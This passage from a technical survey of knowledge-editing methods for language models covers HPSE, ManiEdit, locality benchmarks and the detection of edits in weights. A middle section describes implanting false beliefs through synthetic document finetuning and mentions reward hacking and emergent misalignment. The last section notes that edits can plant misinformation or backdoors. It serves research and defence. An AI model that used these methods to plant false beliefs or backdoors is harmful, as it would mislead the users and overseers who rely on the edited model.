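A model that recalls 1% of the new facts can't be combining them 6% or 8% of the time. The lowest combined scores are therefore probably lucky guesses, helped by three attempts and a rule that only checks whether the answer appears somewhere in the output. Combined scores below about 10% are weak evidence of reasoning, and LoRA is the only editor in the table that clearly scores higher.

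The gap is widest for COIN on Llama 3.1, where the model answers 75.7% of the single questions but only 12.0% of the combined ones. Failing to recall one of the facts can't explain this, because a model that recalled each fact independently 75.7% of the time would have all the facts it needs for 57% of two-step questions and 33% of four-step ones. With FT-M, the same model answers fewer of the single questions (57.9%) but more of the combined ones (28.7%).

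Recitation is a likely cause. On UnKEBench, a separate test with its own passages, Llama 3.1 has an answer diversity of only 17.4 out of 100 after COIN edits, compared with 49.8 after FT-M edits. Answer diversity is 100 minus the average BLEU overlap among a model's answers. Reciting the passage about Louis XV would earn credit on the question about his religion, since the passage mentions Christian Science, but not on the combined question, because Ibn Saud appears only in the other passage.

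### HPSE: learning from a copy that has the passage

Liu and colleagues' remedy, HPSE (Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing), relies on the fact that a model uses new information much better when the information is in its prompt. They take two copies of the original model. The teacher has the passage $c$ in its prompt, and its weights never change. The student answers without the passage, and training changes its weights until it responds as the teacher does.

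The simplest version of this is pure self-distillation. The student writes a reply $y$ to the editing query $x$, and at each token the training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)\right], \qquad \pi^*(\cdot \mid x) = \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

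Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi^*$ the teacher and $\pi_0$ the original model. The student trains on text it generates itself, rather than on the passage's text as in ordinary fine-tuning. Its own text is closer to what it must produce when answering a question.

The student hasn't yet learned the new facts, so its reply may never reach the subjects they cover. For example, one passage describes the albums and collaborators of the musician Tyler, the Creator. When asked to introduce him, the unedited Qwen2.5 started with a date and place of birth and went on to his early career. The teacher can correct only the student's choice of each next word, given what the student has written so far. If that text never reaches the albums, the teacher's predictions about them never enter the training.

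In HPSE, the teacher can also write part of the reply. Let $y_t^*$ be the teacher's most probable next token. The teacher writes this token in place of the student's if

$$\log \pi^*(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}) > \kappa$$

With the settings $\tau = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the teacher supplies the next token when it gives its preferred token a probability that is both above 0.3 and more than about 7.4 times the student's. Suppose the reply so far is "Louis XV practised", and the teacher gives "Christian" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.02. The ratio is 45, so the teacher supplies "Christian", and the student continues from there. If both models give the same word a high probability, the student generates it.

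The full loss uses this mixed text and adds the ordinary loss on the passage:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{HPSE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\rho(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)\right] - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\rho$ is the mixture of student and teacher, and $\lambda$ is 1. An edit takes five rounds. In each round the two copies write one new reply and the student takes eight gradient steps on it. On UnKEBench, the teacher wrote 26.8% of the tokens at first but only 1.7% within three rounds, so the student soon produced most of the missing facts itself.

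Liu and colleagues also show why longer facts should benefit more from HPSE. Suppose a new fact is $\ell$ tokens long, and the student gives each correct token a probability below $\kappa e^{-\tau}$. The student then writes the first $j$ tokens correctly with probability at most $e^{-\tau j}$, which is about 0.25% for three tokens when $\tau = 2$. In pure self-distillation, the student gets almost no training on the later tokens of a new fact, however long the fact is, while in HPSE the training signal grows in proportion to $\ell$. The theorem covers one round of training. It doesn't show that the model can combine facts, because the training text never contains a question that combines them.

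### How much of the gain comes from stepping in

With LoRA on Qwen2.5, HPSE raises recall of single facts from 73.3 to 83.2 and combined recall from 32.0 to 54.7. On Qwen3, combined recall rises from 41.3 to 50.0. The edited Qwen2.5 answers the Louis XV question correctly by writing that he practised Christian Science and then naming its founder. Its accuracy on UnKEBench's questions about single facts also rises from 46.6% to 58.5%, with almost no change in answer diversity.

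Some of the gain in combined recall may come from recalling each fact more reliably. If recall of the facts were independent, the rise from 73.3 to 83.2 would by itself increase the chance of having all the facts for a three-step question from 39% to 58%. Liu and colleagues similarly write that the effect of how well each fact can be used compounds in combined questions. HPSE helps the model recall the facts it needs for reasoning, but these scores don't show that it also improves the reasoning.

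Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from. These results are for LoRA on Qwen2.5.

| Training | Single facts | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only (ordinary LoRA) | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| Pure self-distillation | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| Self-distillation and passage | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| Self-distillation with step-ins | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| HPSE (all three) | 83.2 | 54.7 |

Pure self-distillation recalls fewer single facts than ordinary LoRA, as expected from the coverage problem. Adding either the passage loss or step-ins fixes most of this. Once the passage loss is there, step-ins add only 3.4 points, which is probably five test cases out of 150, since the combined scores all match whole numbers out of 150. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on both the model's own text and some source of the new facts, and the passage works almost as well as the teacher as that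 source. Step-ins help more after ten editing requests in a row, when combined recall is 31.0 with them and 25.0 without them.

The results also depend on which weights the editor trains. HPSE raises FT-M's combined recall only from 5.3 to 8.7 on Qwen2.5 and from 28.7 to 29.3 on Llama 3.1. FT-M changes a single layer, whereas LoRA can change the later layers where a second step might take place. Neither editor works well with many edits. On Qwen3, LoRA with HPSE answers 50.0% of the combined questions after one request, 27.0% after ten and 17.0% after a hundred.

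The scoring rule can also hide how the model reached an answer. In another test, four edits connect Uli Hoene to FC Groningen, the club to cricket, cricket to Australia and Australia to South America. The model must name the continent his employer's sport comes from. In the excerpt Liu and colleagues print, the HPSE-edited model goes from the club to South America without mentioning cricket or Australia. The answer counts as correct, but PokeMQA's stricter score would require the missing steps.

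### Training on thousands of documents

Even combined questions cue the model to look up certain facts. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F would also set an oven to that temperature without being asked about it, and would defend the figure if challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measures this as "belief depth". An implanted fact is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny, and represents it internally as it does facts from ordinary training.

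Slocum and colleagues compare three ways of implanting a false fact in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In prompting, they use the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by Claude. In weight editing, they break a description of the fact into single statements and use AlphaEdit to write these into the model's weights. In synthetic document finetuning, they train the model on about 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all present the fact as true. The documents total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the fact out of the model's output where it isn't relevant.

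To test distant inferences, a model given a false baking temperature for cakes is asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. None of these requests mentions the baking temperature. A second model judges whether each reply fits the false fact or the true one, and replies that don't clearly fit either are excluded. Models generally used the implanted fact after prompting or document training, but not after AlphaEdit.

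Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false fact through either prompting or training on documents. They told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept asserting it, and sometimes used details from the documents to try to persuade the other model. Letting Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens first made little difference, and the model rarely reversed its position partway through.

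The third set of tests uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. After prompting or training on documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. Prompted models pass this test but give in when challenged, so passing it doesn't show that a belief is stable.

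A stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B searched for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way. The table shows which facts implanted through documents the probe failed to detect.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
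| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

Even if the probe detects an edited fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The probe may be responding to words expressing surprise, which are more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages. But the behavioural tests also show that document training is weakest on obvious falsehoods. A model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

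Variety among the documents matters greatly for distant inferences. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of one description with 40,000 documents of many different kinds. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the model used the fact much more in indirect tasks when the documents varied. Testing only with direct questions would have missed this difference.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is less informative about weight editing in general, because AlphaEdit had to store a long description as many separate triples, the kind of input on which its keys collide, and had far less text to learn from. Slocum and colleagues tried more rewordings of each statement, but this didn't consistently improve the results. They didn't test editors built for passages, such as UnKE, so we don't know how deep an edit from a single passage can go.

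### What "belief" means for a language model

"Belief" here describes a pattern of behaviour and internal states, and needn't imply that the model has experiences or a settled view of its own. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to think of a language model. If it is like an agent, it has one set of beliefs, which should be consistent. If it simulates the many people who wrote its training text, each simulated writer has beliefs, and an edit may change only some of them. If it is like a database, its contents needn't agree with one another, and the developers are responsible for making them consistent. The gravity model's two answers would be a contradiction in an agent, but would be unsurprising in a simulator or a database.

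Slocum and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that role-play matters. When they trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that a false fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact once they removed the instruction. When they only labelled the training documents as false, the model still adopted most of the plausible facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training on synthetic documents doesn't make a model's beliefs easier to verify. A tester still has to work out whether the model believes the fact, is playing a role or answers differently in different contexts, just as with a fact it learned in the ordinary way.

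An implanted belief may also fail to have its intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the belief-depth tests to models trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Training on the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which learning to cheat on tasks leads a model to behave badly in other ways.

### When nobody can say what follows from an edit

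Hase and colleagues raise a more basic objection to tests of consequences, which is that for many edits nobody knows what the consequences should be. Suppose an edit states that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. If an edit states that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese. Even for a modest edit, such as one stating that biologists have classified a new species as a vertebrate, experts may disagree about how much this should change the probability that the species is venomous.

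The Louis XV edits have the same problem. Louis XV died in 1774, about a century before Christian Science began and before Ibn Saud was born. The combined question has a clear answer only because the test chains the two edits together and ignores the dates. A model that flagged the edits as inconsistent with these dates would fail, although that might be the more reasonable response. Tests based on real updates, such as a change of prime minister, mostly avoid this problem.

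Hase and colleagues get round the problem by building a small world in which the right consequences can be calculated. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on statements about 100,000 facts, with dependencies they had chosen themselves. For instance, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. After an edit changes person $s$'s place of study, the probability of an occupation $o$ should be

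$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(o \mid u)\, p(u \mid s)$$

where $u$ runs over the possible places of study. The edit changes $p(u \mid s)$, and the training data supply $p(o \mid u)$. In one case, moving the writer Grace Stone Coates to a different university should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

They made the edits with a small LoRA update. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to such a dependent question, the edited model gave the new fact 100% of the time but the right answer to the dependent question only 1% of the time. It often didn't accept the edited statement when the words "is true" followed it. A larger model might do better, and this one never properly learned what "true", "and" or "not" mean. But unclear consequences can't explain the failure, because every answer in this test is well defined.

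## Checking for old answers and damage to other knowledge

An edited model that gives the new answer to every test question about a passage may still give the old answer when asked in another way, recite the passage where a few words would do, or change its answers about other subjects. Questions about the new fact can miss all of these problems, so each needs its own test.

ROME's formula shows how surviving old answers and damage elsewhere are connected. ROME computes its change for one key $k_*$, but the changed matrix acts on every key. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

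$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself. If a reworded question produces a key with a fraction close to 0, the model retrieves the old value. If a question about someone else produces a key with a large fraction, the answer to that question shifts too.

### Old answers that survive the edit

In one test, Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B to say that Colt's Manufacturing Company made the Ford Territory, a car, and that Lech Wałęsa founded Colt's. They then asked the model who founded the company that manufactured the Ford Territory. Whether the edits were made with LoRA or MEMIT, the model answered that the Ford Motor Company made the car and Henry Ford founded the company, so neither edit visibly affected the reply.

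Old knowledge can also return partway through an answer. In the chain of edits about Uli Hoene's employer, the LoRA-edited model correctly gave the new employer, FC Groningen. It then placed the club in the Netherlands, its real location, and therefore in Europe, although the other edits imply South America.

A wrong reply to these questions could come from faulty reasoning or from an old answer that survived the edit. Meng and colleagues' Pierre Curie example separates the two better, because the model gave Curie's old field in response to a reworded prompt that didn't require it to connect several facts.

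A wrong answer after an edit isn't necessarily the old one. Wu and colleagues examined 78 failed MEMIT edits and found the old answer in only 19. The replies about the Penner passage were also mixed. Asked which artists Penner had written hits for, the MEMIT-edited Llama 3.1 replied that it knew of no such person, which would probably have been the unedited model's answer too. The UnKE-edited copy described a Jamaican musician who had written for Sean Paul and Shaggy, which fits the outline of the passage but gets the details wrong.

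A tester therefore needs to know the old answer before the edit. The simplest way is to ask the unedited model the questions, record its replies, and search the edited model's replies for the same names. The questions should approach the fact from several sides and include a yes-or-no question about the old answer, such as "Did Ford make the Ford Territory?" Sampling several replies to each question also helps, because the most probable reply alone won't reveal an old answer that is nearly as probable as the new one.

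### Recitation where a short answer would do

One UnKEBench passage describes Samuel Wells Williams as a film director. When Liu and colleagues asked a COIN-edited Llama 3.1 what awards Williams had won, the model began reproducing the passage from the first sentence. Another passage is about the novelist Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky. Asked when her first novel came out, the COIN-edited model correctly answered 2005, then continued with the passage's account of the book's reception.

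Liu and colleagues present both replies as failures, but the second would probably pass their automatic judge. The judge checks only whether a reply states or clearly entails the expected fact. The model can write up to 200 tokens, which is enough to recite many of these passages. Answer diversity is therefore the only measure in their results that reveals recitation.

It is hard to teach a model more facts without also making it recite more. The next table shows Liu and colleagues' results for LoRA on Qwen2.5, using a subset of UnKEBench.

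| Training | Single facts | Answer diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only (ordinary LoRA) | 47.8 | 63.0 |
| Pure self-distillation | 56.6 | 72.3 |
| Self-distillation and passage | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| Self-distillation with step-ins | 67.1 | 60.2 |
| HPSE (all three) | 62.5 | 60.9 |

Pure self-distillation improves both accuracy and diversity over ordinary LoRA. Adding the passage or the teacher's step-ins raises accuracy further but brings diversity back to about the level of ordinary LoRA. The teacher's prompt may contribute to this drop. The teacher is prompted to state every fact about the subject, so a student trained to imitate its replies is unlikely to learn to answer briefly.

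Answer diversity is measured only on questions about the edited passage. To check whether the passage also turns up in answers about other subjects, a tester could ask about other songwriters and compare the replies with the Penner text. A mention of the *Rolling Stone* interview in an answer about someone else would be a clear sign that it does.

### UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc

Xiong and colleagues built two test sets to measure changes in unrelated answers. UnKEBench-Loc extends UnKEBench, and AKEW-Loc extends the CounterFact part of AKEW. Each edit comes with three pieces of material that it shouldn't affect:

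- A Wikipedia extract of about 100 words on a related topic. A retrieval model finds it, and a filter rejects extracts that contain the same entity and relation as the edit.
- A random Wikipedia extract from outside the 100 most closely related ones.
- A short structured fact from KnowEdit.

The two sets contain 5,925 such items. The score compares the edited model's output with the unedited model's, so a model that the edit hadn't changed would get 100.

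The table gives results for Llama3-8B after single edits from UnKEBench. AdaLoRA and FT-UKE use the settings that worked best in Xiong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The last column shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Editor | Locality, BERTScore | Locality, ROUGE-L | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.49 | 47.90 | −0.52 |
| MEMIT | 83.24 | 60.38 | −0.22 |
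| AlphaEdit | 84.74 | 63.13 | −0.40 |
| UnKE | 82.30 | 53.90 | −0.90 |
| AnyEdit | 86.24 | 60.24 | −1.62 |
| AdaLoRA | 85.80 | 56.32 | −1.26 |
| FT-UKE | 81.11 | 50.04 | −0.20 |

MMLU and the locality tests rank the editors very differently. FT-UKE loses the least on MMLU but has the second-lowest locality scores. AnyEdit loses the most on MMLU and has the highest BERTScore for locality.

Edits disturb related text somewhat more than random text. After AnyEdit, ROUGE-L is 52.71 on related extracts and 59.43 on random ones; after UnKE, it is 51.69 and 55.49. The source of the edits matters even more for the short facts. AnyEdit's ROUGE-L on them is 68.58 after UnKEBench edits but 31.67 after AKEW edits, and UnKE's falls from 54.51 to 28.07. An editor tested on only one set of passages could therefore look much safer than it is.

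These scores measure change, which isn't always damage. BERTScores are around 80 while ROUGE-L scores are around 50, so rewording seems to account for a good part of the difference. Someone would have to check the facts in the changed answers to know how much knowledge the model lost.

An editor can also score well on locality by hardly changing the model, so a locality score means little without a recitation score beside it. When Xiong and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 AKEW passages together, MEMIT's ROUGE-L for locality was 88.05, compared with 55.73 for single edits. But its ROUGE-L for reciting the new passages was 18.69, down from 31.36 for single edits and close to the unedited model's 15.74.

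### What an unchanged MMLU score can hide

Before these sets existed, Deng and colleagues checked UnKE's side effects with five MMLU questions for each edited passage. The unedited Llama 2 chat model scored 29.78% and the UnKE-edited copies scored 29.68%. Because MMLU questions have four options, guessing gives about 25%. The unedited model scored less than five points above that, so the test could detect very little damage.

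One of their fine-tuning baselines, FT-A, shows the weakness clearly. After an FT-A edit, the model's reply to the editing query had a ROUGE-L of 0.92 out of 100, and human raters gave its text 1.47 out of 5 for coherence. Yet its MMLU score was 29.57%, only 0.21 points below the unedited model's. On KEBench, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts about the same subject was 8.6% after FT-A and 96.8% after ROME.

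Deng and colleagues also scored the model's answers to unrelated questions for factual accuracy. The unedited model scored 72.01, the model edited with UnKE 70.95, and the model edited with FT-A 69.82. FT-A nearly ruined the model but scored only about one point below UnKE, so this test isn't sensitive enough to show that UnKE is safe.

MMLU is more informative when the unedited model does well on it. The next table shows Liu and colleagues' MMLU scores alongside accuracy on individual facts from UnKEBench, again after single edits.

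| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 70.3 | 15.3 | 59.1 | 16.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| AnyEdit | 67.0 | 30.6 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| UnKE | 68.6 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| COIN | 65.9 | 53.4 | 67.5 | 35.5 |
| FT-M | 70.2 | 23.1 | 67.8 | 20.5 |
| LoRA | 70.6 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 56.1 |

Qwen3 scores not far above guessing after AnyEdit. After LoRA, it scores 69.0 and has learned almost twice as many of the new facts, so the greater damage here doesn't come from learning more. Llama 3.1 shows a similar contrast, scoring 37.4 after AnyEdit and 67.6 after FT-M.

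AnyEdit doesn't always cause such damage. Xiong and colleagues found a loss of only 1.62 points on the earlier Llama3-8B. They used the version that retrains layer 7, with settings meant for that model, whereas Liu and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings on newer models. Results for AlphaEdit differ in the same way, with a loss of 0.40 points in Xiong and colleagues' test but a final score of 28.5 on Llama 3.1 in Liu and colleagues'. An editor that does little damage to one model may need retuning for another.

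### Forgetting and collapse after many edits

Most of the results so far come from restoring the original weights after each edit. In practice, updates accumulate. After $t$ edits the matrix is $W_t = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t$, and the output for the key $k_i$ of an earlier edit has moved by

$$(W_t - W_i)\,k_i = \sum_{s=i+1}^{t} \Delta_s k_i$$

If this sum is large, the model forgets edit $i$. If the accumulated changes also move the outputs for ordinary keys, the model loses general abilities and may eventually stop producing sensible text, which is usually called collapse.

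Liu and colleagues made up to 100 UnKEBench edits to Qwen2.5 one after another and tested the model only at the end. The table gives the percentage of single facts recalled, with answer diversity in the last column.

| Editor | After 1 | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Diversity after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 29.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 97.0 |
| AnyEdit | 30.6 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 82.4 |
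| UnKE | 25.3 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 64.5 |
| COIN | 53.4 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 41.9 |
| FT-M | 23.1 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 25.9 | 77.4 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 16.1 | 28.7 |

Deng and colleagues describe UnKE as robust under sequential editing, but here it retains almost nothing after 100 edits. FT-M's recall rises at first, so later edits don't always erase earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues average recall of the whole passage, recall of single facts and answer diversity into one score, which can mislead. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit scores 33.0 and LoRA 21.4, although LoRA recalls 16.1% of the single facts and AlphaEdit 0.2%. AlphaEdit's score comes almost entirely from the diversity of its answers, which are nearly all wrong.

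Models forget faster when each request contains several passages. On MQuAKE's single facts, Qwen3's recall with LoRA falls from 68.3% after one request to 14.9% after ten and 3.6% after a hundred. Training with HPSE delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, as recall falls from 82.8% to 41.5% and then 10.3%.

### ManiEdit: why unusual keys are cheaper to move

*ManiEdit* tackles both forgetting and collapse, starting with the choice of keys. AnyEdit takes its keys from the end of each chunk, wherever that falls. Such a key may lie in directions that ordinary text uses constantly, and changing its value then disturbs a lot of other knowledge.

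To measure this, let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[kk^{T}]$ be the average over keys from ordinary text, which ManiEdit estimates from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. A weight change $\Delta$ moves the output for an ordinary key by an average squared distance of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2$$

Suppose the edit has to move the output for one particular key $k$ by a vector $R$. The smallest disturbance that achieves this is

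$$\min_{\Delta k = R} \lVert \Delta\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2 = \frac{\lVert R \rVert^2}{k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}k}$$

The denominator, $k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}k$, is the key's leverage. It is high for keys that point in directions that are rare in ordinary text. For example, in a two-dimensional space, ordinary keys might have an average squared size of 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. A key of length 1 then has a leverage of 0.01 if it points along the first direction and 1 if it points along the second. Moving its value by the same amount causes 100 times as much disturbance when the key points along the first direction.

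Apart from a constant factor, leverage is already the denominator in ROME's update. ROME takes the key as given, whereas ManiEdit uses leverage to choose the keys. It cuts the passage at the tokens with the highest leverage, which the paper calls semantic pivots. For 500 UnKEBench passages, this gave 1,427 keys on Qwen2.5, or fewer than three per passage.

Changing an unusual key disturbs little other knowledge because little other text produces a similar key, but a question about the same fact might not produce one either. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, since replacing the pivots with AnyEdit's fixed chunks lowered ROUGE-L on paraphrased questions in all six settings, by 4.62 points on average.

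### Shielding earlier edits

ManiEdit treats the model's original knowledge and its earlier edits differently. For original knowledge, it penalises disturbance to ordinary keys without forbidding it. AlphaEdit forbids it, which leaves less room for new edits. For earlier edits, ManiEdit uses a projection matrix $P$ that removes the directions of their keys. It starts with $P_0 = I$, the identity matrix. After one edit with a single key $k$, and leaving out a tiny constant for numerical stability, the projection becomes

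$$P_1 = I - \frac{kk^{T}}{k^{T}k}$$

so $P_1k = 0$. Each further edit removes its own keys in the same way. For edit $t$, with keys $K_t$ and wanted values $V_t^*$, ManiEdit finds the $\Delta_t$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W_{t-1} + \Delta_t P_{t-1})K_t - V_t^* \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta_t\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2$$

The first term fits the new passage using only directions that earlier edits left free. The second limits the disturbance to ordinary text.

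ManiEdit then adds $\Delta_t$ to the weights, so some of each new edit still reaches the old keys. Adding $\Delta_t P_{t-1}$ would make the shielding exact, because $P_{t-1}$ turns every earlier key into zero. The paper measures this leakage over 500 edits, separately from the size of the wanted change. Without shielding, the median update acts about 9 times as strongly on all earlier keys together as on its own keys. Shielding lowers this ratio to about 0.3, though in the worst case it is still above 2.

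The edited layer in Qwen2.5 has plenty of room for further edits. Its keys have 18,944 dimensions, and 1,427 keys take up at most 7.5% of them. At the same rate, the free directions would last for at least 6,600 passages, though the accumulated disturbance to ordinary text might cause problems long before that.

### After 500 edits

The *ManiEdit* experiments edit 500 UnKEBench passages one after another. The next table gives ROUGE-L scores after the last edit. MOSE, an editor designed for sequential use, multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to them. The scores without an edit come from Xiong and colleagues' tests of the same models.

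| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, original question | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase | Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | Llama3-8B, original question | Llama3-8B, paraphrase | Llama3-8B, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.88 | 24.02 | – | 23.67 | 23.52 | – |
| MEMIT | 16.89 | 16.73 | 16.35 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| UnKE | 8.12 | 10.55 | 6.38 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| AnyEdit | 15.94 | 15.49 | 15.29 | 14.40 | 13.95 | 15.62 |
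| MOSE | 31.72 | 30.87 | 27.39 | 31.76 | 30.95 | 26.88 |
| ManiEdit | 39.43 | 38.07 | 32.03 | 37.30 | 35.61 | 32.26 |

MEMIT, UnKE and AnyEdit score below the unedited models, so editing has made the models worse as well as failing to retain the passages. ManiEdit scores highest in every column, but only about 12 to 14 points above an unedited model. After a single edit, by comparison, several editors score close to 100 on the original question. ManiEdit therefore retains a modest part of what the 500 passages contain, far short of reliable recall.

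ManiEdit doesn't score highest on every test. With Llama3-8B on the MQuAKE part of AKEW, it scores 32.70 on single facts, while MOSE scores 44.41. On the original questions in that part, ManiEdit scores 30.03, while GRACE, which stores edits separately and leaves the model's weights unchanged, scores 52.57. When the questions are paraphrased, GRACE falls to 21.13 and ManiEdit scores 35.34.

ManiEdit's advantage is clearer in general ability. The table shows Qwen2.5's accuracy before and after the 500 edits.

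| Test | Task | Before | After ManiEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film review | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| MNLI | Implication, contradiction or neither | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.4 | 64.9 |

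Three other editors went through the same test. Models edited with AnyEdit and RECT, which trims small entries from MEMIT-style updates, collapsed within 100 edits. Their MMLU scores fell to 9.5% and 9.3%, well below chance, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Models edited with MOSE lasted longer on some tasks, such as RTE, where accuracy was 45.5% after 200 edits and 4.0% after 500.

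Four of ManiEdit's six scores barely change, but its MMLU score falls by 5.5 points. That drop is more serious than it looks, because the unedited model scored about 45 points above guessing and the edits removed roughly an eighth of that margin. The collapse results cover only one model, Qwen2.5, and these three competing methods.

Both forms of protection seem necessary. Replacing the shielding of earlier edits with a penalty lowered ROUGE-L on the original UnKEBench questions from 37.30 to 6.40 on Llama3-8B and from 39.43 to 29.14 on Qwen2.5. Replacing the penalty that protects original knowledge with AlphaEdit's stricter rule lowered the scores to 9.13 and 24.12. Removing the pivots lowered them much less, so most of ManiEdit's stability comes from how it protects other keys rather than from which keys it edits.

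A longer run on Llama3-8B doubled the number of edits to 1,000. ManiEdit's ROUGE-L on the original questions fell from 37.30 to 34.99, while MOSE's fell from 31.76 to 20.57, below the unedited model's score.

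## Finding traces of an edit in weights and activations

The tests so far judge an edit by the model's answers. An edit also changes the model's weights or activations, and a tester can sometimes tell from these that the model was edited, or even work out the edit's content, without knowing which questions to ask.

A user may look for traces of an edit because they suspect tampering. Anyone can upload a modified model to a public site such as Hugging Face, and knowledge editing can plant misinformation, bias or backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour). This user often has only the current weights. A developer may want to undo a bad edit while keeping the good ones, or find out whether a wrong answer came from the pretraining data or a later change. A researcher who implants a fact to study how models learn needs the edited model to resemble one that learned the fact normally, and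 a conspicuous trace is a sign that it doesn't.

Anyone who kept the original weights can subtract them from the current ones to see which matrices changed, and can restore them to undo every change. Most of the methods for triples are meant for people who don't have the original weights.

### The pattern a rank-one change leaves

ROME's weight change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Every row of the change is therefore a multiple of the same row, and a matrix with this property has rank one. Here is a small example, with $W$ as the original matrix and $\Delta$ as the edit:

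$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&4&4\\2&4&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&5&4\\2&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $W$ are at right angles, so the cosine between any two is 0. After the edit, the cosines are between 0.95 and 0.98, because the edit pulls all three rows towards $(1, 2, 2)$.

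A singular value decomposition also exposes the edit. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a size called its singular value. The three singular values of $W$ are all 1, while those of $W+\Delta$ are 10, 1 and 1. The largest component is exactly $\tfrac{10}{9}\Delta$, so someone who had never seen $W$ could still read off the direction of the edit. Removing that component leaves

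$$W + \Delta - \tfrac{10}{9}\Delta \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.89&-0.22&-0.22\\-0.22&0.56&-0.44\\-0.22&-0.44&0.56\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the edit also removed part of the original matrix. $W$ left the vector $(1,2,2)$ unchanged, whereas this matrix maps it to zero. Removing an edit is therefore easier than restoring the original matrix.

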